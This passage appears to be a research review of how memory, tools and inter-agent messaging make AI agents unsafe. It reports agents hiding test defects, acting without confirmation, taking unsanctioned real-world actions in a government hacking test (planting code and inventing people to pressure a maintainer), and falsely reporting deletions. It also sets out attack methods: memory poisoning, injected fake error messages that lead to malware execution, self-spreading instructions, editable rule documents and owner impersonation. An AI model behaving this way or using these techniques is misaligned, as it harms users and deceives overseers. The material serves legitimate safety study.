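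Notes changed the agents' judgement as well as their actions. After conversations in which a user complained that feedback had let errors through, Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. After requests for kindness, Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's weaker poem to a better one 55% of the time, up from 21%. An agent that reviews other agents' work could presumably pick up a similar bias from an unrelated conversation.

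### Errors in writing and errors in use

An agent can introduce an error when it writes a memory, for example by recording a one-off permission as a general rule. It can also misuse a memory later by applying a properly limited record to a situation it doesn't cover. To separate the two, Liang and colleagues replaced the agent's note with a raw transcript of the earlier session. The transcript contains exactly what the user said, so any resulting harm must come from how the agent applies it.

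Transcripts alone led Sonnet 4.6 to act without asking in 33% of the coding scenarios, so errors in using memory are enough to cause harm. Notes usually caused much more harm than transcripts. The gap was widest in the test-repair experiment, where Sonnet 5 hid defects in 82% of runs with notes and 1% with transcripts. But when the agent had to apply a batch of supposedly reviewed decisions, transcripts were about as harmful as notes for several models, and Liang and colleagues cannot yet explain why.

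Overbroad writing does not seem to explain the whole gap between notes and transcripts. A model judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction, but the narrower notes still led to unsafe actions in 79% of runs, compared with 86% for the broadest. GPT-5.6 wrote a standing rule in only 15% of its permission notes, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models, and its notes still increased unsafe actions. Notes are also shorter than transcripts and read more like orders, which may matter as much as their scope.

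This weakens the argument that readable memory makes agents easier to oversee. An owner can read every note in the file, but in this experiment reading would not reliably have identified the dangerous ones. Running the agent with and without each note would have done so, but that requires a separate test for each note and each kind of task.

The experiments don't show how often any of this happens in practice. Liang and colleagues wrote the earlier conversations themselves, simulated the high-stakes actions and chose tasks to which the memory should not apply. The tasks were short, and the harness loaded one note automatically, but a deployed agent may have to find the right one among thousands. Five of the six models come from one company. In the test-repair experiment, each model's result rests on only six notes, reused 100 times each. Opus 4.8 hid defects in 8% of runs after five repair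 sessions, 41% after ten and 18% after fifteen, which suggests that the results depend a lot on how each note is worded.

### Memory that an attacker has altered

In memory poisoning, an attacker tries to plant a false or harmful entry in the agent's memory. The early experiments, such as AgentPoison and the *Agent Smith* simulation from 2024, used models that are now obsolete, so their results are mainly of historical interest. Several groups have since tested models from 2026.

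*Hidden in Memory*, from May of that year, is useful because it separates the stages. For an attack to work, the agent has to write the harmful entry, retrieve it during a later task and then act on it, so

success rate = share written × share of those retrieved × share of those acted on

*Hidden in Memory* (2026) gives results for five models. When the later request was related to the attacker's goal, the attack succeeded about 44% of the time against GPT-5.4 (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.447) and about 59% of the time against Sonnet 4.6 (0.76 × 0.987 × 0.791). Sonnet 4.6 kept more harmful entries out of its memory but acted on a larger share of those that got in. A developer protecting both models would have to concentrate on a different stage for each.

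Across all five models, the rate was 44% to 75% for related requests and 0% to 8.5% for distant ones. Retrieval explains part of this drop, since the agents found the entry in at most about half of the distant cases. When they did find it, they acted on it no more than 17% of the time. By contrast, the notes about confirmation in Liang and colleagues' experiments carried over easily from coding to everyday life. The harness had loaded those notes automatically, and a rule against asking for confirmation fits almost any task. The figures for writing overstate how often a single attack variant would work, because an entry counted as written if any one of several variants succeeded.

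Retrieval is also a poor measure of harm. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), agents built on GLM-5.3-Flash and the memory system Letta retrieved the planted content in every later task, but fulfilled the attacker's aim in only 15%. With GPT-5.6 Luna in place of GLM, the agents retrieved it in 72% of tasks and fulfilled the aim in 46%. A monitor that flagged every retrieval would therefore flag the GLM agents more often, even though they fulfilled the attacker's aim less often.

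Models also differ widely in other experiments. *MemForm* (2026) reports results for five ways of interfering with an agent's memory. In one set of tests, their average success rate was 37% for Claude Sonnet 5, 66% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 81% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and rates were somewhat higher in another set. With clean memory, the same models made errors in at most 2.5% of cases in either set. Real attackers would not find the five methods equally easy, and the paper warns against treating the averages as a single estimate of risk.

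The 2026 results show that poisoned memory is still a practical problem for recent models. They don't give a typical attack success rate, because attacks and definitions of success differ between benchmarks.

### From a remark to a permission

Memory can also create a permission that nobody gave. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, describe a case from their experiments that runs as follows:

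1. A manager allows a buyer to order lunches and coffee from a supplier, TableWorks, for up to $6,000.
2. A later message narrows the permission to lunches.
3. An entry in the company's purchasing software then lists the supplier under lunches and reception refreshments. The entry only describes the supplier, and the software has no authority to change what the buyer may order.
4. The model that maintains the agent's memory reads the entry and adds reception refreshments to the stored permission.
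5. Someone requests $6,000 worth of reception refreshments. The agent consults its memory, finds a matching permission and places the order.

The error occurs in step 4, when a remark from one source takes on the authority of another. No attacker is involved, and the purchasing software's entry may be accurate. A monitor that compares the order with the agent's memory in step 5 would find nothing wrong. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that update their own memory and skills, makes the more general point that legitimate information can become unsafe when it is reused outside the conditions under which it was valid.

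*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthMem-Bench, a benchmark for studying this error in one agent's memory. It contains 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair include the same claim, such as where the user lives, but in one the user states it and in the other it comes from a tool, a third party or the assistant itself. The same task follows both histories, and the agent should act on the claim only if the user made it.

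Zhan and colleagues combined seven models with seven sets of instructions for writing memory, most of them adapted from widely used software. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model stored at least some claims as though they had more authority than their source could give them. The other combination avoided this error by storing none of the unauthorised claims. Error rates in the 48 combinations varied widely, from under 3% to 44%. On average, the models left out 74% of the unauthorised claims. They stored the other 26%, and gave about two thirds of those claims too much authority.

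The models therefore avoided many errors only because they had forgotten the relevant passage. When Zhan and colleagues told them to keep it, the error rate rose from 22% to 56%. The rate fell to 10% when they also told the models to preserve who had said the passage and whether the user had endorsed it.

They then tested the use of memory separately by supplying the stored sentence themselves. When the sentence didn't mention its source, the models took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases and the permitted one in 49.4%. Similar rates are to be expected because the two memories contained the same words. Naming the source in the sentence only reduced the rate of forbidden actions to 40.5%. Adding a separate label that stated what the claim could authorise reduced it to 5.8%, or 2.7% when the sentence also named the source.

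The 50.3% figure applies only when the damaged memory is already in place. When Gemini 3.1 Pro both wrote the memory and acted on it, it took the forbidden action in 59 of 350 cases, or about 17%. With labels assigned automatically by another model, the count fell to zero, and the number of permitted actions hardly changed. This result is promising for provenance records, but it comes from a single pipeline. It also assumes that the harness correctly records which messages came from the user and that an attacker cannot change those records.

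Cerruti and colleagues followed permissions as they changed over time in purchasing, cybersecurity and finance. Seven models took turns writing the memory, and two others acted on it. When the writer saw the whole history at once, the acting models carried out about 1% of unauthorised requests. When the writer updated its previous notes after each new batch of messages, as a long-running agent would, the figure rose to 15% for plain text and 28% for structured records, even though structured records are easier to inspect.

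Once a false permission was in the structured records, the acting model used it in 99.0% of trials. That number is less alarming than it looks, because Cerruti and colleagues selected acting models that followed a correct memory perfectly and gave them no access to the original messages, so the models had little reason to doubt what they read. A real agent could look up the manager's email, if something prompted it to. The scenarios are also synthetic, but a similar loss has happened outside the laboratory. Cerruti and colleagues cite a February 2026 report of an email agent whose harness compressed a long conversation and lost the owner's instruction to confirm before acting. The agent then deleted more than 200 messages it was only supposed to review.

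### Undoing a bad memory

Cerruti and colleagues also replaced the false permissions with correct ones and ran the same requests again. The acting models then carried out an unauthorised action in only 1 of 390 trials. This is good evidence that the memory caused the failures and shows that repair can work. But the researchers had a hidden ledger of the true permissions, which an owner would not have. When they let the writing models look for errors in their own structured memory, the models corrected only about 2% of them.

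A more practical repair is to discard the notes from time to time and rebuild them from the full history. This reduced unauthorised actions from 28% to 4% without reducing legitimate ones, although the writing model had to read up to three times as much text. The benefit can disappear quickly. In a small follow-up test, the rate was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading message, but 48% when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. Rebuilding also requires the owner to have kept the original messages.

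Rollback means returning memory to an earlier state and undoing what followed from a bad entry, including other notes the agent derived from it. Ding and colleagues call it "the rarest capability" in the lifecycle of stored information. Their survey covers published research, so it is indirect evidence about commercial products, but it suggests few developers have a tested method to adopt. Chen and colleagues coded a larger collection of 683 papers and also found little evidence on repairing later entries derived from a bad one.

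They also point out why such evidence is hard to produce. A researcher can demonstrate an attack with one successful run, but demonstrating a recovery requires showing that the harmful information will not return through any summary, copied note or learned procedure it has already influenced. Blocking one bad action does not show this, because the cause may still be in memory. Even a perfect rollback of the agent's files does not reverse payments it has made or messages it has sent.

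### When other agents influence the memory

The experiments so far concern one agent's memory, or a memory that one model writes and another uses. Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, come closer to studying a group. They asked 13 models multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after a discussion in which the other agents were told to argue for a wrong answer. To test memory, they had the model being tested summarize the discussion and then answer again in a new conversation with only that summary.

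During discussion, GPT-4o abandoned 46% of the answers it had originally got right, and GPT-5 abandoned 27%. When the agents had to rely on the stored summary, these figures fell to 37% and 3%. In this set-up, where peers had no assigned roles, 12 of the 13 models were less misled through memory than during the discussion. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, whose rate rose from 62% to 85%.

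This finding goes against the expectation that memory makes social influence worse, at least for a single discussion. The evidence is limited because the models date from 2024 and 2025 and the peers followed a script. The results for peers with assigned roles, such as a false expert, are also unreliable when the models have memory. For GPT-5, the paper gives an error rate of 39% but also reports that under 2% of the model's correct answers changed. Since GPT-5 got about 18% wrong on its own, these two numbers can't both be right.

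Making agents more sceptical can also make them abandon correct answers. Xu and colleagues trained a Llama model only to resist false accounts, and it gave up 38.5% of its correct answers even when its peers' accounts were true. Training on a mixture of good and bad advice reduced this to about 1% and kept most of the resistance.

*MemPoison* (2026) compares different ways of planting false memories in agents. Across ten agents, false memories moved between 55% and 67% of answers towards the attacker's target. Those that came from another agent or a tool's output did so more often than those from the user. This is a reason to worry about messages between agents, but the study measures how false memories enter an agent and provides little evidence about whether that agent passes them on.

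In Cerruti and colleagues' experiments, notes written by one model influenced what another model did. Swapping the acting model changed the rate of unauthorised actions by less than one percentage point in each field, so the error persisted whichever model read the notes. An organisation would gain little protection from using a different model for each agent if they all relied on the same faulty notes. However, the two models never exchanged messages, so the acting model couldn't ask where a permission came from, and the model that wrote the notes couldn't learn that it had made a mistake.

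Cerruti and colleagues discuss two related benchmarks that each cover part of what is missing. GateMem tests who may retrieve an entry when agents share memory on behalf of several people, but not whether permissions remain accurate. MASDrift tests how limits on an agent's authority weaken as agents delegate work to one another, but it does not include persistent memory.

None of these designs varies agents' memory independently of their contact with each other, so none can test whether the combination matters. A study that did so would also need to track an erroneous entry through several agents' notes, with a monitor in place, to show whether the error becomes harder to catch as it passes from one agent to the next.

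## Controlled experiments on messages that lead to tool use

An agent with tools can act on a false message, for example by running a stranger's program on its owner's computer. Researchers have mostly tested this in systems where one agent, the orchestrator, splits up a task, and sub-agents carry out the parts and report back. The orchestrator has to rely on these reports, but a sub-agent may have taken its report from a web page that anyone could have written.

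### From a web page to a running program

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, tested three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. A typical attack on a system with an orchestrator went as follows:

1. The user asks the system to read a file or web page that an attacker has prepared.
2. A sub-agent opens it and finds what looks like an error message, with instructions for fixing the error.
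3. The sub-agent reports the error to the orchestrator.
4. The orchestrator treats the report as a technical fault and tells another sub-agent, which can run code, to apply the fix.
5. The "fix" is a program that gives the attacker control of the computer.

In the main test, the harmful program ran in 45% to 64% of attempts on average, depending on the framework and how it chose which agent acted next. These averages are approximate, since a simple mean of the paper's rates for each model is higher for AutoGen (67% to 77%). The test used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5, all now outdated.

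When the user openly asked for the same kind of harmful program, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran one. When the request arrived as a sub-agent's error report, systems built on GPT-4o ran the program in 58% to 90% of attempts. GPT-4o's tendency to refuse open requests therefore gave little protection once the request looked like routine debugging. The Gemini models carried out about 40% of requests even when the user asked openly.

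In several runs, one agent's refusal or warning did not stop the other agents from proceeding. One coding agent recognised the program as malicious and wrote a warning beside the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code. In another run, the coding agent refused to write the program, so the file-reading agent wrote one and a third agent ran it.

Triedman and colleagues also tried three older kinds of prompt injection on the same systems, and these almost never worked. They conclude that they had found a new kind of weakness, but the attacks they compared differ in wording as well as in route, and all of them targeted groups of agents. The comparison doesn't show what a single agent with both a browser and a shell would have done with the same false error message. They trace the problem to the "confused deputy", which security researchers described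 in 1988, in which a program with legitimate authority is tricked into using it on behalf of someone who has none.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) makes the stronger claim that failures of this type cannot occur in single-model systems because they require messages between agents. By definition, an agent working alone cannot fail through such messages, but the same harm could still occur in another way. Only an experiment can show whether adding agents makes that harm more likely.

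### One agent against several

*OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack on an agent that answers questions from a staff database. Ordinary users could see only a public table, while privileged users could also see a private one containing social security numbers. The attacker, who could write to the public table, planted an instruction there and waited for a privileged user to ask a question that led the agent to retrieve it. The access controls worked as designed, but the agent was by then acting with the privileged user's permissions and could read the private table.

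In one version of the experiment, the attacker wanted the database agent to copy the private numbers into the public table. The agent had the same database tools whether it worked alone or received its questions from an orchestrator. The results table gives the average number of queries needed for one successful theft, so a lower number means a more vulnerable system. The ranges cover databases of three sizes.

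| Model | Database agent alone | With an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12–42 | 8–13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 167–250 | 42–63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23–39 | 24–62 |
| o4-mini | 250 or more | 225–500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No thefts | 78–500 |

Adding an orchestrator made the attack roughly three to five times as likely to succeed against GPT-4.1. Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt alone but failed occasionally with an orchestrator, although its two lowest rates correspond to about one success each. Gemini became slightly safer, and o4-mini's failures are too rare to compare. This direct comparison of one agent with two shows that adding a second agent can make an attack more likely to succeed, but the effect depends on the model, and all five models date from 2025.

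The experiment provides less evidence about tools. Naik and colleagues also built systems with an agent that could send email, but the attacker in those systems wanted the numbers emailed out. Sonnet 4 never failed in these systems. The attacker's aim changed along with the tools, so this result doesn't show that an email tool makes a system safer. Naik and colleagues suggest that Sonnet 4's training may have made it wary of suspicious email addresses.

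They then added two more agents, one for writing reports and one for scheduling, and kept the attacks identical. The attack's success rate changed little against GPT-4.1 mini but fell by more than half against Gemini, from one in every 14–20 queries to one in every 33–46, so adding agents does not always make a group more vulnerable.

Which model read the planted text mattered more. When the sub-agents ran on GPT-4.1 mini and the orchestrator ran on Sonnet 4, between one in 16 and one in 6 queries led to a theft. With the two models swapped, the rate was never higher than one in 84, and in most of the tests no theft succeeded. In the first setup, GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the planted instruction so that it no longer looked suspicious, and Sonnet 4 saw only the paraphrase.

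### A weak reader and a strong orchestrator

In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) examined this problem with newer models and two widely used coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents answered 180 questions about invented facts by searching a folder that contained the genuine record and at least one forgery. A careful reader could notice that each forgery was dated earlier than the record it supposedly corrected and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

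A strong model (Opus 5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex) either searched the folder itself or had to delegate the search to a sub-agent. The sub-agent ran on a weaker model (Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.6 Terra) or, as a control, on the same strong model. The table shows how many of the 180 answers matched the forgery. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Product and forgery | Strong model alone | Weak model alone | Strong delegates to weak | Strong delegates to equal |
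|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, false expert note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, false correction notice | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Codex, false expert note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, five forged documents | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex, false correction notice | 172 | – | 180 | – |

In the control condition, shown in the last column, delegation to an equally strong model caused almost no errors, so the handover alone can't explain the failures. Delegation also caused no errors when the folder contained no forgery. The errors appeared when the strong model received the evidence through a weaker model.

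Wang and Mannby emphasise that strong models working alone made only two such errors in 1,080 trials. That count excludes forgeries that fooled the strong model anyway, such as the correction notice in Codex. When the researchers removed the two flaws from this notice, Opus 5 alone gave the wrong answer 175 times and GPT-5.6 Sol gave it all 180 times. Delegating to a weaker model therefore matters for forgeries that only the strong model would catch.

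The paper's title is also a little too strong. Against five forged documents, Claude Code with a weak sub-agent made 75 errors, far more than Opus 5 alone but far fewer than the 136 that Haiku 4.5 made alone. The owner also couldn't have learned which answers to distrust by testing Haiku alone, because the combined system was wrong on 57 of the 136 questions that Haiku got wrong, the number expected by chance.

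Claude Code keeps the sub-agents' reports, so Wang and Mannby could check what reached the orchestrator. Opus 5 pointed out the forgery's missing origin in all 180 trials when it read the five documents itself, but Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96. The orchestrator gave the wrong answer 22% of the time when the report mentioned the missing origin and 64% of the time when it did not. But a similar loss of information made no clear difference with the false expert note, so missing warnings are only part of the explanation.

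The orchestrator also checked less when it delegated, averaging 3.2 rounds of tool use compared with 6.3 when it searched the five-document folder itself. The attack did not work in a code repository, where a quick search can confirm a claim. Wang and Mannby suggest that an orchestrator that delegates can still check claims but has no occasion to, though they haven't tested this by forcing or forbidding a check.

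Agents may also treat a message differently depending on how it arrives. In another test, models accepted the same false report 85% of the time when it came back as a sub-agent's result and 46% of the time when it came as a message from a fellow agent, though the 46% figure is based on only 39 trials. A harness designer can change how a report arrives without changing the model.

These experiments measured wrong answers to two-option questions. They are close to the path that Triedman and colleagues studied, but they stop before the agent takes a harmful action. An agent that accepts a forged record about a supplier could go on to pay the wrong account, but Wang and Mannby did not give the agent access to an account for making payments.

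### Instructions that spread by message

An agent that can send messages can also pass on the instruction that misled it. Triedman and colleagues summarise two early studies of how such instructions spread. Lee and Tiwari (2024) found that self-copying instructions got groups of agents running on GPT-4o to take harmful actions more than 80% of the time. Cohen and colleagues sent a self-copying prompt through a simulated company's email assistants. Its success depended heavily on the model and on how the assistants retrieved old messages.

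In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with a wider set of tools. They call an agent infected if it has adopted a planted idea or instruction. In most of their tests, the agent must also have adopted the aim of spreading that idea or instruction. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite the planted text and kept the versions that spread best, so the results describe deliberately improved attacks.

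In one experiment, six coding agents shared a set of files and could run commands, save notes and message each other. One agent started out infected with a planted text about AI dominating humans and could only send messages. The text spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of the Gemini agents abandoned their work and edited start-up files so that the text would keep reappearing. The most serious action, an attempt to contact the internal server that manages the cloud machine, occurred in one of 20 trials.

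A second experiment combined memory, tools and contact between agents. Agents met in pairs, each on its own machine. The planted instructions told them to use their machines to do things like create an advertisement, delete a user's files or install software from an unknown source. The harness wiped the agents' context windows after every meeting, so an infected agent could pass its instruction on only if it had saved it to a file.

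Agents that had saved the instruction in SOUL.md, which the harness loaded automatically, infected 55% of the agents they met. Those that had saved it elsewhere infected 17%, mostly because they never tried to pass it on. As in Gu and colleagues' model, an instruction keeps spreading only if each carrier infects more than one other agent on average. Each carrier would therefore need to meet at least two agents at the 55% rate, or six at the 17% rate. The agents chose where to save the text, so this isn't a controlled comparison. A direct test would prevent some agents from editing SOUL.md and leave everything else the same.

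The instructions in this experiment would stop spreading if researchers removed any one of the files, the messages or the tools for writing files. That follows from the design and doesn't show that the combination is dangerous in practice. The infection rates are more informative, and they varied greatly between models. Sonnet 4.6 was immune to these instructions and often warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant. But GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as Haiku 4.5, a less capable model, so an owner cannot assume that a stronger model is safer.

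Agents with a task to do passed on fewer infections, mainly because the task distracted them, and agents that believed they were on a social network were more suspicious. When Papadopoulos and colleagues built a small imitation of Moltbook, they failed to produce an instruction that spread through posts alone. They had moderate success with Gemini 3 Flash only after changing the software that the instruction told agents to install so that it overwrote SOUL.md directly. The agents' ability to run code made up for a message that persuaded too few of them.

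The pattern of connections also affects how far an item travels. In the coding experiment, infection was much rarer when the first agent could reach only one other, which then had to infect the rest. Part of this drop may be due to the researchers having selected the planted texts in a group where the first agent could reach everyone. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) found a similar pattern for false claims. Each agent that held a false claim passed it to an average of 0.86 others when the agents formed a ring, and to 1.21 when a few agents had many connections. A claim tends to die out when this average is below 1 and spread when it is above 1, so the layout alone could decide the outcome. That experiment examined what agents stated, not what they did with tools.

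### When other agents catch the error

A warning was the most effective defence in the *Mind Viruses* experiments. Papadopoulos and colleagues added a paragraph to SOUL.md describing ideas that promote their own spread, and infection fell almost to zero. It stayed low even when the researchers tried to develop new instructions that would infect the warned agents. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the infected one to remove the instruction from its own SOUL.md. Communication between agents could therefore remove an infection that memory had preserved, but it did so in the same way the infection spread, by one agent persuading another to rewrite its instructions.

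Warnings protect some models better than others. *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) reports an attack on multi-agent web systems that succeeded 83% of the time with GPT-5.2. Strengthening the agents' role descriptions lowered this only to 67%, but the same change protected Claude 4.5 almost completely. The GPT agents never reported the attack, even when they resisted it. When it succeeded, the owner saw what looked like an ordinary software crash. An overseer relying on agents to report attacks would not have learned of this one in either case, and the attacker could have tried again.

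Checking against the original evidence has produced better results. In a simulation by Wang and Mannby, an attacker misled one agent, which then reported its conclusion to another. Five models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, played the receiving agent and gave the wrong answer in 95% to 98% of cases. The models had only the report, so these error rates are a poor measure of their judgement. When a verifier supplied the original source, they made no errors in 780 trials.

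A smaller test in a working harness had a baseline of 15 errors in 40 trials. Requiring the sub-agent to quote the original record reduced this to 3, and adding a verifier that was told only that the files might be unreliable reduced it to 1. These numbers are too small to rank the two methods. Having the orchestrator read the record itself eliminated the errors, but developers use cheaper sub-agents to save money, and this gives up much of that saving.

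Other agents can also stop a leak by not repeating it, as two agents did in a group chat described in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) after a third revealed a secret. In the same paper, a prompt failed in all five attempts against an orchestrator but succeeded in three of five when the attacker repeated it up to 15 times. These are too few trials to estimate rates, but an agent that refuses once may not keep refusing.

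### Runs with live internet access

Most of these experiments took place in closed environments. But in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents live internet access during a test of their hacking skills. It had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations.

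Mythos 5, a model from Anthropic, took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, so they are not independent events. The agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

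Internet access extended what the agents could do, since without it none could have contacted the maintainer. The runs do not isolate the effect of tool access on behaviour, because AISI reports no matching runs without the internet. The task may also have pushed agents towards extreme measures. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules, although agents also overstepped when they had what they needed to solve it. AISI cannot yet say how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

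The runs also did not exclude communication. AISI started the agents separately, but one posted public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse accounts and files it had left behind, and later agents found and used them. To separate the two influences, AISI would have to repeat the challenge with and without internet access, and delete whatever each agent had left online before starting the next.

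The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July. AISI discovered it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of that alert. It had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked.

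## Laboratory deployments of agents that share chat and email

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them. Each agent had its own rented computer, an email account, persistent storage and unrestricted shell access. The agents Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn shared one Discord server and ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Doug and Mira shared another and ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers could write to agents they did not own, and most of their attacks were ordinary conversation.

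The study describes sixteen numbered cases. Many involve only one agent and the people writing to it. For example, an agent named Jarvis refused to give a stranger the social security number in its owner's email, but then forwarded the whole email, including the number. Five cases (4, 9, 10, 11 and 16) concern communication between agents.

### Conversations without an end

In case 4, the researchers tried to start a task that an agent would never finish. The first two of their four attempts used Ash alone. When a researcher asked it to watch its files until nothing changed, Ash stopped after about three minutes. The researcher then asked it to record the time of each check in the same file it was checking. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and announced "Setup Complete!" When asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted that resources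 would be wasted and that the processes would be hard to stop later. It left the existing programs running and offered to build a larger version.

The other two attempts put Ash in contact with Flux. In one, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second Flux, as described earlier. Ash worked out what was wrong but did not step in, and Flux recovered after about six minutes. In the last attempt, a researcher told each agent to answer the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days. The agents designed a protocol for coordinating with each other and saved it as a skill, a file of instructions that an agent can load when needed. Flux also scheduled a job to check for Ash's messages indefinitely.

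Talking to each other gave the agents an endless supply of messages to answer, and the scheduled job and saved skill could outlast the conversation. But Ash had already created endless processes without another agent involved, so the underlying fault can occur without contact between agents. The loop used only about 60,000 tokens, or perhaps 45,000 words, and a limit on the number of replies would have ended it. The owner took more than a week to intervene, although there may have been no hurry in a planned experiment.

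### Help and warnings

In case 9, Doug had learned with human help to download research papers, and Shapira and colleagues prompted it to teach Mira to do the same. Doug's first instructions failed because Mira's computer had no browser and the paper archive blocked it as an automated visitor. Mira tested each suggestion and reported what had gone wrong. Doug then proposed another address, which worked, and posted a script for installing a browser.

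Doug's stored experience was useful to Mira only because Mira had the tools to try it out and could write back. The same exchange could have passed on a bad habit. The exchange also shows that an owner's list of an agent's tools can go out of date, since one agent can explain to another how to install more.

In Case 16, a researcher separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused, but Mira complied. Their owner later reminded them to check their email, and each posted a summary of its recent activity in their shared channel. After reading Mira's summary, Doug warned that the same person had asked them both to do the same thing, which it considered social engineering (manipulating someone into giving up information or access). Mira agreed to stop complying and asked their owner which policy to follow.

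This is a small example of the pooling of weak signals discussed earlier. Neither agent could have known from its own records that the researcher was approaching both of them. The agents' tools made the request risky, and the summaries brought what each agent remembered into the shared channel. However, the owner's reminder had prompted the exchange, and the warning came too late to prevent Mira from moving the file. Doug and Mira ran on the same model but first responded differently, which shows how misleading a single run can be.

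### Rules in a document that someone else can edit

Case 10 did the most damage of the five. A researcher who did not own Ash proposed that they write a "constitution" for running the Discord server. Ash stored a link to the document in its memory file, but the text was on GitHub, where the researcher could keep editing it.

The researcher then added "holidays" with special rules. On one, Ash was to manipulate other agents into shutting down, and on another it could send professional emails without permission. After a reminder to check what day it was, Ash followed the rules and sent Flux a manipulative email. When the researcher added a table of "banned members" and asked Ash to enforce it, Ash removed several people from the server, including members of the research team.

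Ash also gave Jarvis the link. No person had told Ash to do this, although other agents had asked about the constitution. Shapira and colleagues describe this as extending the attacker's control to a second agent. They do not report that Jarvis obeyed the document or that Flux shut down, so the case shows only a route by which instructions could spread.

The note in Ash's memory was only a link, so an owner who read the memory file every morning would have seen the same harmless line while the linked rules became hostile. Saving a copy of the text instead would have kept the rules at the version Ash had helped to write.

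Ash used its tools to follow the rules, sending emails and expelling people from the server. Contact with other agents gave the attacker more targets, but Ash could have expelled people with no other agent present, so the expulsions look like a problem of memory and tools. The email to Flux seems to have needed memory, tools and contact with other agents, though nobody repeated the attack with one of them missing.

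### Accusations

Several researchers tried to impersonate Ash's owner, Chris. One changed their Discord display name to "Chris" in a channel where Ash was already suspicious of them. Ash checked the account's permanent ID and refused to cooperate. But when the researcher opened a new private channel under the same name, Ash's earlier suspicions did not carry over, so it accepted the name, deleted its own memory and instruction files on request, and let the researcher reassign administrator access.

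In case 11, which took place after the two weeks, a researcher used this method to spread a false accusation. Posing as Chris, she told Ash that someone called Haman Harasha was threatening Chris and all Jews. (The name is Hebrew for "Haman the wicked", the villain of the Book of Esther.) She told Ash to warn all its email contacts and to ask other agents to write about the threat on Moltbook. Ash sent the emails, and within minutes several participants had asked her about them. Ash could not post on Moltbook because of an unrelated suspension.

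Ash could spread the accusation widely because it had stored contacts and an email account. Shapira and colleagues present the case as defamation within a community of agents, but the responses they describe came from people. They do not report another agent believing or repeating the claim.

Better evidence that agents make accusations came by accident. Ash had deleted a secret password at the sender's request and written a public post about doing so. Acquaintances of the researchers then told them that an outside agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for credential theft. That post has since disappeared. An agent that read only the accusation would have had as much reason to believe it as Mira had to believe Doug's warning.

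### Attacks that failed

The agents also resisted many attacks. One researcher asked an agent to publish a fake system update containing encoded instructions for other agents. The agent decoded the text, found orders to send identifying data to an outside address, and refused to post it. It also ignored instructions hidden in a picture, false claims that its safety settings were off, and more than 14 variations on made-up administrator tags. As in Triedman and colleagues' experiments, a plausible story worked better than crude injections.

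Another agent refused to forge the sender's address on an email. Jarvis would not alter stored emails directly, even though it had the technical access and had already disclosed their contents.

In case 15, a researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner, whose Discord account had supposedly been stolen. Both agents rejected the story, which was false, and congratulated each other on Discord. But they had checked it by asking that same Discord account, so if the story had been true, they would have trusted the thief. Their agreement added no security because both relied on the same flawed check.

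A failed attack is weak evidence that an agent is safe. Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner of an agent named Ash before one of them succeeded through a new private channel.

### Reports that did not match the system

Several agents reported doing things they had not done. Ash, for example, received a secret password by email and had no tool for deleting individual emails. After the sender pressed it several times, Ash wiped its local email set-up and reported that it had deleted the password. The wipe had removed Ash's own access to the account, but its owner found the email still in the online mailbox.

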